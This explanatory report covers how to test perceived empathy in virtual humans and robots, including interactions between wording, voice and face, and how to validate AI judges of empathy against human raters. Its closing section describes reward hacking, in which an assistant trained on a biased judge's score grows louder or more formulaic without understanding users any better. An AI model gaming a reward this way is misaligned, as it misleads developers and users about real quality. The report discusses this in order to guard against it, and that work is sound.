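The warm voice adds 1.5 points to warm words but only 0.3 to cold ones, so a tester who tried the two voices only with cold words would conclude that tone hardly matters. Adding the separate gains also underestimates the combined score. Starting from 3.1, warm words alone add 1.0 and a warm voice alone adds 0.3, which predicts 4.4 for the two together. The actual score is 5.6, which is 1.2 higher, the same as the difference between the voice's gains with warm and cold words.

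A contrast of zero would mean that the gains add up. A negative contrast would mean that the two together raise the score by less than the sum of their separate gains, either because they overlap or because the score cannot go above the top of the scale. For example, if warm words in a flat voice already scored 6.5 out of 7, a warm voice could add no more than 0.5.

The contrast may have arisen because the warm voice made the warm words more convincing, or because the flat voice made them sound like a script. A fifth group that only read the warm words would help distinguish these explanations. If that group rated the text at 5.5, the flat voice would be lowering the ratings and the warm voice would be adding almost nothing.

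Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because the contrast contains the random error of all four averages. In this example, the average effect of the warm voice is 0.9. With 30 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of that effect is 0.22. The contrast has twice that standard error, which gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.1. Researchers need four times as many people to estimate an interaction as precisely as the average effect of one channel, so a small study may find no significant interaction even when there is a large one.

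Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested embodiment and wording together in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*. Sixty people talked to either Pepper, a humanoid robot, or a chatbot with a voice, and a language model gave each agent either empathetic or neutral wording. The robot scored 25.3 for perceived empathy with empathetic wording and 25.7 with neutral wording. The chatbot scored 24.1 and 24.8. The effect of wording differed between the two agents by (25.3 − 25.7) − (24.1 − 24.8) = 0.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

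The empathetic wording didn't raise either agent's score, so there was no effect for the body to strengthen or weaken. The result therefore doesn't show that a body and empathetic words work independently. Darwesh and colleagues suggest that the empathetic cues may have been too subtle. The topic can't have helped either, because the conversations were about a fictional woman who needed volunteers rather than the users' own troubles.

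### Animation crossed with voice

Broadbent and colleagues varied both a virtual human's movement and its voice. In their study, 158 adults watched online videos of a character called Carina telling six emotional stories written by ChatGPT. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned Carina expressive or plain animation and a neural or standard synthetic voice. Neural voices come from networks trained on recorded speech and usually sound more natural than the older standard ones.

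Expressive animation increased people's empathy and made Carina's movement and voice seem better matched. In their comments, people said the animation conveyed emotion better than the voice did. They thought the standard voice suited the sad and fearful stories better than the more natural voice.

A likely explanation is that a voice can sound natural without sounding sad. A neural voice's pleasant, composed delivery could clash with a story about loss, while an older voice's flatness could be mistaken for sadness. This explains the sad story better than the fearful one, since frightened people seldom sound flat, though listeners might hear a stiff voice as tense. Broadbent and colleagues call for research on voices that can change to express different emotions. Carina's two voices may not have done this well. Testers could check the explanation by asking listeners how sad or afraid each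 voice sounds when it reads neutral sentences.

The effect of the voice therefore depended on the emotion in the story, which is an interaction too. Averaging the ratings over all six stories would have hidden it. A company that chose a voice by its overall naturalness score might pick one that does badly in the sad conversations where empathy matters most.

As with the monologues in Du and colleagues' test of gestures and voices, people rated their own empathy toward the character, not how empathic she seemed. Those who thought her voice and movement matched the story also reported more empathy. The match may have increased their empathy, or being moved by the story may have led them to judge the performance more generously.

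### A virtual human and three moods

*Effects of interaction modalities and emotional states on user's perceived empathy* (2025) tested how empathic people found MetaChatBot, a language model connected to MetaHuman (software for making realistic digital people) and given a voice, gestures and facial expressions. Thirty-six people used three forms of interaction in each of three moods (happy, neutral and sad). They rated MetaChatBot as more empathic than a text-based version, and it affected their emotions more strongly.

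People perceived more affective empathy when they started out happy or sad than when they started out neutral, which makes sense because a neutral user gives an agent little emotion to respond to. By contrast, in the experiment with body sensors, people who felt negative emotions rated the mirroring agent lower. Although the agent seemed to share their feelings, happy and sad users kept the same social distance from it or increased it.

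An overall advantage over text doesn't show whether sad users gain more from a virtual human than other users do. That requires another contrast:

(virtual human, sad − text, sad) − (virtual human, neutral − text, neutral)

If the result were well above zero, a support service would have a good reason to pay for the animation even if it made little difference to everyday questions. The voice, face and gestures were also tested together, so the advantage over text can't be attributed to any one of them.

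When each person tries every combination, earlier conversations can influence later ones. In *First impressions count*, 63 people met an empathic and a neutral virtual therapist, in either order. The empathic therapist established more rapport with people who had strong feelings about their problem, and the neutral therapist established more with those whose feelings were weaker. In both groups, the rapport from the first meeting persisted whichever therapist came second, so ratings of the second therapist partly reflected the first. Varying the order stops this carryover from favouring one version overall, but the carryover can still make the versions look more alike than they are. Testers can check for this by analysing only each person's first conversation.

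### One channel out of step

Chang, Sohn and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Multimodal Emotion Conditioning and Affect Consistency*, tested what happens when one channel expresses a different emotion from the rest. They built a system called ACTOR, which gives a virtual human's words, voice, face and body the same emotion, and used it to create Lexi, a pupil who explains to a teacher why she is late. Each line had six versions. In the happy version, for example, Lexi mentions that her headache is better, and in the sad one she begs the teacher not to blame her.

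In some videos all four channels agreed. In others, the voice, face or body expressed a different emotion, while the words always kept the intended one. A total of 199 people each watched 25 of the 300 videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well Lexi's response matched each of the six emotions. The table shows the ratings for the intended emotion:

| Intended emotion | All consistent | Different voice | Different face | Different body |
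|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.76 | 3.83 | 3.81 | 4.18 |
| Angry | 4.87 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 4.39 |
| Happy | 4.39 | 3.48 | 3.49 | 3.45 |
| Bored | 4.40 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Sad | 5.37 | 4.75 | 4.05 | 4.69 |
| Surprised | 4.11 | 3.72 | 3.62 | 3.69 |

A single inconsistent channel lowered every score. The average drop was 0.93 points for the wrong face, 0.82 for the wrong voice and 0.66 for the wrong body. Scores for sadness fell most with the wrong face and scores for anger with the wrong voice, while scores for happiness fell by about the same amount whichever channel was wrong.

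Chang and colleagues conclude that the voice and face contribute more than the body. The body's smaller effect may partly reflect the quality of the gestures, since clearer gestures might have had a larger negative effect when they were wrong. In a preliminary test with silent clips, 18 people matched the faces to their emotions 77 per cent of the time and the body movements 71.5 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent.

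A neutral channel could weaken the perceived emotion as much as a conflicting one. Making Lexi's face neutral while every other channel stayed sad lowered the sadness rating from 5.37 to 3.99. Viewers seem to treat an expressionless face as evidence that the character isn't very upset.

The experiment used four channels, but it can't provide an interaction contrast. Some videos have only the voice wrong and others only the face, but none have both wrong, so M00 is missing. A second wrong channel might do as much damage as the first or hardly any. The words were never the inconsistent channel, so their contribution is also unknown.

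The ratings measure emotion expression rather than perceived empathy. A response can be consistent across all channels but still wrong for the user's situation.

### Agents that listen

Grounding is how people in a conversation keep checking that they have understood each other. In *Empathic Grounding*, Arjmand, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) argue that when someone talks about their feelings, a listener also has to show that they have understood those feelings. They tested this with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, which interviewed 18 people about a recent experience of pain. A hidden operator chose when to move on to the next question, but the robot produced its own response to each answer.

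For one group, the robot kept a neutral face, nodded at random and said something like "Noted" or "OK". For the other, GPT-3.5 received the person's words and facial expression and chose the robot's short remark, its expression and whether it nodded. The GPT-3.5 version scored significantly higher on a scale of empathic listening. When asked how well they and the robot understood each other, people gave this version 4.78 out of 7, compared with 3.13 for the neutral one. All nine people in the GPT-3.5 group said afterwards that the robot had listened to them, compared with three of the eight people with usable data in the neutral group.

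Responding to what someone has said can make a robot seem more empathic, but the experiment doesn't show which channel made the difference. The remarks, expressions and nods all changed together, and Arjmand and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions may not isolate a single factor. They chose "Noted" because it resembles what people hear in ordinary clinical interviews. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding whether to replace a standard interview than for deciding whether to pay for an expressive face. Testing empathic and neutral remarks with both expressive and neutral faces would show how much the face contributes.

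Seeing the user's face didn't always improve the robot's response. One person smiled while confirming that they had recently been in pain. The robot nodded with a neutral face and praised their honesty and strength. Without information about the smile, GPT-3.5 would have expressed sympathy and looked concerned. Arjmand and colleagues present this as a case where the facial expression helped, but people often smile out of politeness, so concern might have been the better response.

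The robot also tended to interrupt, because it treated any long pause as the end of an answer. The pause setting was the same in both groups, yet six of the eight people with the neutral robot mentioned interruptions, compared with four of the nine with the empathic one. The groups were very small, but people may be more forgiving of bad timing when the rest of the agent's behaviour is good.

Poppe, ter Maat and Heylen found signs of the same leniency in an earlier experiment, *The Effect of Multiple Modalities on the Perception of a Listening Agent*. Ten people took turns talking to a virtual listener. Either a real listener in another room or an algorithm controlled when it nodded, and the software switched between them at random. The speaker pressed a "yuck" button whenever the behaviour didn't seem human. Speakers pressed it 1.33 times a minute when the algorithm was in control and 0.42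 times a minute when the person was.

In half of the conversations, the virtual listener also had facial expressions. While the algorithm controlled the nods, speakers pressed the button about 1.58 times a minute when they saw only nods and 1.11 times when they also saw expressions. (The paper prints these two figures in the opposite order, but its conclusion makes sense only in the order given here.) The nods were no better timed when expressions were added, since in both conditions about 10 per cent of the algorithm's nods came within a second of one chosen by the real listener.

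Poppe and colleagues conclude that a face makes people less likely to object to bad timing. The evidence is weak because the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), though ten people would rarely be enough to detect one. Speakers who saw the face may instead have objected less because its expressions always came from the real listener, even when the algorithm controlled the nods, so they were still getting some human feedback. In either case, a tester looking for faults in an agent's timing should also test it without the face, which might conceal them.

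### What else changes when a chatbot gets a body

Studies that compare a text chatbot with a virtual human usually change more than the channels, and differences in wording are the easiest to overlook. A language model may write a shorter, more casual reply for speech, and people could prefer that reply even as text. Testers can avoid this problem by generating each reply once and using it in both versions, but a reply that reads well may be tiring to listen to. A company choosing between two finished products should use the wording that suits each, although the result won't show what the virtual human's body contributed.

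A virtual human also tends to respond more slowly, because the software has to produce speech and movement after writing the reply. Lim and Yalçin list processing delays among the main obstacles to smooth interaction with embodied agents, and people in Darwesh and colleagues' experiment wanted faster answers. Delaying the text reply to match the virtual human's would make the comparison fairer.

Novelty is harder to control. Far fewer people have talked to a robot than have typed to a chatbot, so participants may rate a robot highly just because it is new to them. But people who already knew Pepper rated their interaction with it at 4.66 out of 5, compared with 3.90 for those who didn't. They may have found it easier to use, or may already have liked robots. Repeating the conversations over several weeks would show whether the difference between text and the virtual human shrinks as people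 get used to both.

A face can also affect attention. Users may listen more closely to an agent that looks at them, or they may watch its mouth and miss what it tells them. A short memory test about the agent's replies would help detect either effect. If users of the virtual human remembered more, its higher empathy score might be partly due to their paying closer attention to the same words.

Finally, most studies use a single character, so their results depend on its looks. If people find that character attractive or eerie, a halo effect could change how understanding they rate it. Using several characters would show whether a result holds for virtual humans in general or only for that one.

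### Separating a channel's presence from its content

Lisetti (2013) and colleagues showed why a comparison between text and an expressive virtual human needs a third version. They tested an interactive health programme about drinking as text alone, with a neutral virtual counsellor and with an empathic one. People rated each on scales from −2 to 2:

| Rating | Text only | Neutral counsellor | Empathic counsellor |
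|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and sociable | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Trust | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.51 |
| Intention to use | −0.45 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

On the first rating, which included how empathic the counsellor seemed, the empathic version scored 0.54 points higher than the text version. This difference combines two opposite effects, since adding a neutral counsellor lowered the rating by 0.33 points and making the counsellor empathic raised it by 0.87. All three differences were statistically significant. If the researchers had tested only the text and empathic versions, they would have underestimated the benefit of the counsellor's empathic behaviour and missed that adding a body without empathy lowered the rating.

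On intention to use, however, people leaned towards the neutral counsellor and against the text, though the difference missed the strict threshold Lisetti and colleagues set for multiple comparisons (p = 0.032, against a threshold of 0.017). People may therefore find a virtual human more appealing to use than text but less understanding.

The neutral version controls for the effect of having a body, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the face, because the empathic counsellor also reflected people's answers back to them in words. *Effects of embodiment and personality* (2025) describes versions that separate the channels better, though for personality rather than empathy. The first had only dialogue, the second added an animated human whose personality came through only in the dialogue, and the third also gave that human expressive movements. Both animated versions conveyed personality in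 their dialogue, so a difference between them would be easier to attribute to the movements.

Even a neutral face, such as the one Park and colleagues used, is an imperfect control because it can seem cold. Adding a version with replayed expressions gives four steps, all with the same words and voice:

| Version | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|
| Voice alone | |
| A face that only blinks and moves its lips | The presence of a face |
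| Expressions replayed from another user's conversation | Emotional movement |
| Expressions chosen for this user | A response to the user |

Suppose these versions scored 4.0, 3.6, 4.7 and 4.8 for perceived empathy. The complete virtual human would beat the voice alone by 0.8 points, but only 0.1 of that would come from responding to the user. A developer could then use lively stock expressions and save the cost of analysing users' emotions. The replayed expressions should come from a conversation about a similar event, because a smile recorded in response to someone's good news would unfairly lower the third version's score.

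Testers could run each of the last two versions once with warm words and once with cold words. The interaction contrast would show whether a responsive face helps in general or only when the agent's words also show some understanding.

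## Replacing human raters with AI judges

Testing many combinations of words, voice and face takes hundreds of human raters, so researchers often use an AI model to do the rating instead. These AI judges are fast and cheap, and many published scores for chatbots and voice assistants come from them. But they can replace people only where their ratings match people's, and how well they match depends on the channel, the question and which people they are compared with.

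### What the judge receives and returns

The tester gives the AI judge a rubric, which describes the quality to rate and what each score means. The judge also receives the reply, usually with whatever the user said before it, and returns a score and often a short explanation. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric with three levels to rate the delivery of spoken replies. "Good" means a warm, calm tone with patient pacing and natural pauses, "fair" allows a slightly rushed or flat tone, and "poor" means a cold or mechanical voice.

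An AI judge of speech can work from a transcript, a caption or the recording itself. A transcript omits the tone of voice. A caption describes the tone in words, but only as much of it as the captioning model detected.

The judge can score each reply separately or compare two replies and choose the better one. Comparisons reveal smaller differences, but many models favour a reply because of its position, so testers should run each comparison in both orders. Separate scores avoid that problem but often bunch at the top of the scale. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, an AI judge gave one GPT model averages of 4.97 to 5 out of 5 on all seven criteria, while crowd workers did not give it perfect scores. If every reply gets a 5, testers cannot calculate a correlation with people's ratings.

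### Agreeing on the ranking but not the scores

Suppose a person and an AI judge rate four replies to "I'm fine, it's only a job" from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Person | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, glad that's sorted." | 1 | 2 |
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | 2 | 3 |
| "That must be hard." | 3 | 4 |
| "It sounds as though it mattered to you." | 4 | 5 |

They rank the replies identically but never give the same score, because the AI judge is always one point more generous. Whether they agree depends on the statistic:

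| Statistic | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of identical scores | 0% |
| Kappa | Exact agreement beyond chance | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with credit for near misses | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute) | Share of the variation that comes from the replies, not the raters | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | The same, ignoring a constant gap between raters | 1.00 |
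| Rank correlation | Agreement on the order | 1.00 |

Kappa corrects for the matches that two raters would get by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If we paired the scores in the example at random, about 19 per cent would match, so kappa is (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = −0.23. The usual weighted kappa looks at the size of the gaps:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap with random pairing)

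Here that is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71.

A developer could rely on this judge to pick the best of the four replies, but not to accept every reply that scores at least 4, because the judge would accept two and the person only one.

Agreement between human and AI judges also depends on whether researchers compare single replies or averages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of traits such as deference and guardedness in models' responses. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single responses. They were much higher for each model's average rating, because averaging partly cancels out random errors. An AI judge may therefore be reliable enough to rank chatbots but not to identify a single bad reply.

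### Checking text judges against readers

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (April 2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4o as a judge of empathy. Five chatbots talked to simulated users who defended bad behaviour and became increasingly hostile. Three trained raters scored 70 of the conversations with the same rubric as GPT-4o, without knowing its scores.

The raters' intraclass correlation for empathy was 0.72. This is the reliability of their average rating, and the standard conversion gives about 0.46 for a single rater. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a similar pattern for another subjective task, with 0.49 to 0.55 for single raters but acceptable reliability for their average. Validating an AI judge against only one human rater is therefore a weak test, since a low correlation could be due to the human rater's unreliability.

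GPT-4o's empathy scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the raters' average. Even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.85, because the average contains error. A correlation of 0.65 is fairly good, but the judge and the raters would still disagree roughly a quarter of the time about which of two random conversations was more empathic. A high correlation was also easier to achieve because one of the five chatbots was far worse than the others. For ethical guidance, the correlation was only 0.34, so a judge that does well on one quality may do badly on another.

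Deng and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 score the conversations. Its scores ranked the five chatbots in the same overall order as GPT-4o's, but differed on the effect of extra training in emotional support. GPT-4o scored Emotional-LLaMA, a version of Llama 3 with this training, 0.34 points higher than Llama 3 for empathy on a ten-point scale. Gemini scored it only 0.02 points higher, so a developer's conclusion about the training would depend on the choice of judge.

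*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2026) tested an AI judge on support written by people. The 968 participants tried to comfort an AI system playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job. The judge rated three helpful behaviours from 1 to 5: encouraging the person to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding. It also rated three unhelpful ones: giving unwanted advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions. The overall score is the helpful total minus the unhelpful total, so it ranges from −12 to 12.

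Another 150 people read pairs of these conversations and chose the one they found more empathic. They picked the higher-scoring one 51 per cent of the time when the scores differed by 1 point, 73 per cent when they differed by 5, and 93 per cent when they differed by 10. Readers evidently can't notice a one-point difference, even if a large sample makes it statistically significant.

The ranking based on people's choices correlated at 0.75 with the judge's scores and at 0.85 with a ranking based on the judge's paired comparisons. However, Kumar and colleagues had sampled conversations evenly across the range from best to worst. Two versions of a good chatbot would differ much less, so the judge would probably agree with people less often about which was better.

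### Which questions a text judge can answer

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and AI models rated 200 text conversations on 21 questions from four rating schemes, including EPITOME. Agreement, measured by median weighted kappa, was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers.

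These figures don't show that the model was as good as an expert. The researchers compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings, which contains less error than one expert's ratings. An expert compared with the same median would probably have scored higher than 0.58.

The results also varied widely between questions:

| What the question asks about the reply | Two experts | Experts and Gemini |
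|---|---|---|
| Whether it explores the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| How much practical advice it gives | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Whether it communicates understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Whether it shows understanding of feelings (single "empathy" question) | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| How far it dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Agreement was high on questions and advice because they are easy to recognise in a transcript. Gemini did badly at judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, which a support service would especially want to catch. The experts considered the reply "we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everybody has.

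The same question can also be easier to judge in other material. Experts seldom agreed about EPITOME's interpretations here, but in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), the model and human raters agreed more on interpretation (an intraclass correlation of 0.75) than on any other aspect of empathy, and least on emotional reactions (0.60). A judge that works on therapy transcripts therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on forum posts.

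Many papers report an F1 score instead of kappa. F1 treats the human label as correct and combines the judge's false alarms and misses into one figure. If the human rating is 7, a judge's rating of 6 counts as just as wrong as a 1. F1 also tends to be lower on longer scales. Experts' F1 scores averaged 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point scale but only 32.0 on a seven-point scale, so a low score may be due more to the scale than to the judge.

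Experts may be the wrong standard for perceived empathy. For six questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the replies. The recipients' ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median weighted kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). An AI judge that closely matches experts could therefore be a poor guide to whether users feel understood. The researchers caution that recipients and crowdworkers may agree more only because both give generous scores. Rank correlations would help to settle this because they ignore how generous each group is overall.

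### AEQ-Bench

A judge of spoken empathy has to assess the voice as well as the words. Luo and colleagues tested this with *AEQ-Bench*, a set of 1,885 English items that each pair a recording of a human speaker with a short written context. The recordings come from a television series, online videos and podcasts, and a studio.

Some items keep the recording and change the context. "Then just give him some money" could be about a struggling relative or a political candidate, and a supportive reply would differ in each case. Other items keep the words and context but change the tone. "Sometimes you really need to quarrel to solve problems" suggests frustration if the speaker sounds angry, and a practical view of conflict if they sound calm. A GPT model wrote the contexts, and human annotators revised the roughly 30 per cent that didn't fit.

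Nine models replied to these items. GPT-4o-Audio's replies changed a lot with the context (4.85 and 4.38 out of 6 on the two sets of recordings) but little with the speaker's tone (2.17). Qwen-Audio scored highest for adapting to tone, but mainly because it described the speaker's voice instead of answering.

Twelve students and three AI judges then rated a sample of the spoken replies. On the three-point delivery scale, GPT-4o-Audio's ratings were consistent with human ratings 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent between two human raters. The AI judge therefore seems to do as well as a human rater.

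However, Luo and colleagues counted agreement leniently. They looked at pairs of replies and counted two raters as consistent in any of three cases:

- Both put the replies in the same order.
- Both gave the replies equal scores.
- One gave equal scores and the other gave scores at most one level apart.

Suppose one rater calls both replies "good" and a second calls one "good" and one "fair". They count as consistent, though only the second noticed a difference. Under this rule, two raters who picked among the three levels at random with equal probability would be consistent 63 per cent of the time. A judge that called everything "good" would count as inconsistent only when people's scores for the two replies were more than one level apart. The 88.7 per cent is well above chance, but the oldest judge, Qwen2-Audio, scored only 66.3 per cent.

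High consistency didn't prevent the judges from choosing a different winner. These are the average delivery scores for the television recordings, where 1 is good and 3 is poor:

| System that replied | People | GPT-4o-Audio as judge | Qwen2.5-Omni as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.13 | 1.89 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.15 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.09 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 1.45 |
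| Baichuan-Omni | 1.73 | 2.02 | 1.57 |

Human raters ranked GPT-4o-Audio third, but both AI judges ranked it first. Qwen2.5-Omni also rated GPT-4o-Audio above itself, so a judge's bias toward its own voice can't fully explain the difference. In EchoMind, an AI judge also scored GPT-4o-Audio's vocal empathy higher than human raters did.

Luo and colleagues then tried a five-point scale, and consistency fell to 43 per cent. They don't specify whether the lenient rule applies to this figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The scales also measure different things, since the three-point scale rates how supportive the voice sounds, while the five-point scale runs from barely recognisable vocal cues to expressive, humanlike speech. Still, the result gives no reason to trust the judge to make fine distinctions.

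Giving the judge captions of the voices, written by Qwen3-Omni, as extra evidence didn't solve the problem. The captions tended to describe synthetic speech too favorably, for example as "calm, gentle, and empathetic", which made the scores too high. Asking for objective captions brought the scores closer to people's but made them too low. A caption can also leave out a subtle cue that matters. If it describes a shaky "I'm fine" as "quiet speech", a judge that relies on the caption can't take the shakiness into account.

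### Louder, wordier and happier voices

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta et al., September 2026) tested whether speech judges respond to features that shouldn't affect their scores. It audited six judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models trained specifically to assess speech. The judges rated naturalness or overall speech quality, not empathy.

The researchers changed one feature of a clip at a time. Five of the judges could compare two clips, and 15 listeners judged a sample of the same pairs. The table shows how often the changed clip won, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.50 means no preference:

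| Changed clip | Compared with | AI judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | Same clip at normal volume | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| More detailed wording | Concise wording with the same meaning | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Happy delivery | Neutral delivery | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Sad delivery | Neutral delivery | 0.40 | 0.22 |

All five AI judges favoured the louder clips, and so did human listeners, although turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech itself. Agreement with people is therefore not enough to show that a judge is valid, because both can make the same mistake.

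The AI judges preferred detailed wording much more strongly than the listeners did, and the listeners' slight preference could be due to chance. Length alone didn't explain the judges' preference, since adding silence to the concise clip or repeating its words didn't make the judges prefer it. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length hardly changed its preference (0.70 in both cases).

On emotional delivery, the AI judges and human listeners differed most clearly over happiness. Three of the five judges favoured happy speech over neutral speech, while listeners leaned towards neutral. Both groups marked down sad speech. The human sample covered only 60 pairs, 15 of them for happiness, so it can show only large differences.

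These preferences often did not show up when the judges scored each clip separately. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and normal clips identical scores but favoured the louder one in direct comparisons. The order of the clips also affected the results. When another judge, SpeechJudge-GRM, compared detailed and concise wording, it chose the second clip in 92 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Huo and colleagues averaged over both orders to cancel this out.

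The judges' explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the result. One judge's explanations of the volume test always used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody", but never "loud", "loudness" or "volume". A developer who read them would think the louder voice was more natural. Repetition was easier to spot, but four judges still mentioned it in only 6 to 28 per cent of their explanations.

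A judge with an empathy rubric might not have the same preferences, so testers need to repeat the experiment with that rubric. If the preferences do carry over, a judge that favours volume could penalise a suitable voice, because empathetic speech tends to be quieter than neutral speech. A judge that favours detail could reward a long reply when the user wanted a short one, and a judge that favours happy speech could reward a cheerful condolence. The listeners disliked sad speech in clips with no conversation around them, but the same subdued voice might seem right after news of a death.

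### StanceBench

*StanceBench* (Wang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) asked judges about empathy itself, along with eight other attitudes such as politeness and honesty. The speakers, mostly actors, improvised conversations in assigned roles. For empathy, the judge heard one speaker and decided whether they sounded compassionate and supportive, or callous and unsympathetic.

Empathy was the easiest of the nine attitudes to judge. In random pairs of one speaker with an empathetic role and one with a callous role, the five judges scored the empathetic speaker higher 87 to 96 per cent of the time. For honesty, the figure was only 50 to 72 per cent, where 50 is chance.

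But these speakers were playing opposites, and telling them apart is much easier than ranking two polite voice assistants. Wang and colleagues also left out conversations in which a judge often changed its answer when they swapped the order of the two options, and this probably improved the results.

Qwen2.5-Omni could infer much of the answer from the words alone. When it received only transcripts, its score for empathy fell from 85 to just 82 per cent. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess tone of voice. The judge also didn't hear the other speaker, so it could tell whether someone sounded compassionate but not whether their response suited the person they were talking to.

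The AI judges' empathy scores correlated with people's scores at between 0.56 and 0.97. Six people rated 122 clips, about 14 for each of the nine attitudes, so these correlations are too imprecise to show which judge is best.

### Judging faces and gestures

These checks all used text or sound, so they don't show whether an AI model can judge empathy in a virtual human's face or gestures. Some automatic measures exist for faces, such as those in *GLARE*, but comparing an agent's timing with a human listener's is different from predicting how empathic people will find the agent. In the webcam study, GPT-4o mini identified most expressions in single photographs but fewer than half in sequences of video frames, and a model that misreads an expression would find it hard to judge whether it is empathic. Newer models may do better.

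Researchers could test an AI video judge on clips that people have already rated, such as those from the nodding experiment. The judge should rank the animated listeners much as people did. It should also, like people, give similar scores to nods with a predicted form and nods that varied at random. If it strongly preferred one kind of nod, it would be responding to something that viewers don't notice or don't care about.

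### What a sound validation needs

Validation of an AI judge should start from the decision the judge will inform. If a developer wants to know whether users feel understood, the human ratings should come from users, not only from experts reading transcripts. The human raters and the AI judge should also receive the same material.

Several people should rate each reply so that the researchers can report how much the raters agree. The replies should include ones of similar quality from good agents, as well as obvious failures. The researchers should compare the AI judge's rankings and scores with the human ones, both for single replies and for each agent's average, and report the results separately for each channel and question. A single overall correlation could hide a judge's failure to notice dismissive replies.

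The controlled comparisons that test a questionnaire for halo effects can also test an AI judge. The judge's score should fall about as much as people's scores when a warm voice becomes a bored one, and stay the same when the voice only gets louder. For ordinary use, Huo and colleagues recommend setting all recordings to the same loudness and trimming silence from both ends before giving them to the judge.

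An AI judge also needs regular rechecking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI systems that mark essays, found that some were consistently much harsher than others, which the usual agreement statistics didn't show. Providers could also change a model without notice or withdraw it in the middle of a study. Testers should therefore record the model's exact version and regularly have the judge rescore a fixed set of replies that people have rated. If its scores for that set go up, a rise in the agent's score may be due to a change in the judge.

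### Training an agent on the judge's score

Developers can also use a judge's score as a reward in training, and a grading model such as EmoS could supply it. This makes the judge's faults more serious. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher scores to louder voices. This doesn't affect a comparison between two equally loud assistants. But if a developer trains an assistant on those scores, its louder replies get more reward, so training makes it louder. Its score then rises even if it understands users no better, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

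A reward for empathic wording could similarly lead to formulaic replies. In the coaching study, Kumar and colleagues measured how much each supporter's messages differed from the most similar messages by other supporters, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. Randomly chosen conversations from the human participants averaged 0.44, while those in the top tenth for empathy averaged 0.35 to 0.38. Four AI models playing the supporter also got high empathy scores, but averaged only 0.18 to 0.20. The judge therefore gives high scores to replies that closely resemble one another, although this isn't an example of reward hacking because the models had not trained on its scores. Training on those scores might do little to discourage a formula.

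A judge validated before training may not be accurate afterwards, because the agent may learn to produce replies unlike any in the validation sample. Developers should have people rate new replies throughout training and keep those ratings out of the reward. A second AI judge is a cheaper check between rounds of human rating, but it may have the same faults as the first. In the speech audit, for example, all five judges preferred louder clips. If the judge's scores keep rising after people's ratings have levelled off, the developer should stop training and find out which features of the replies are raising the scores.
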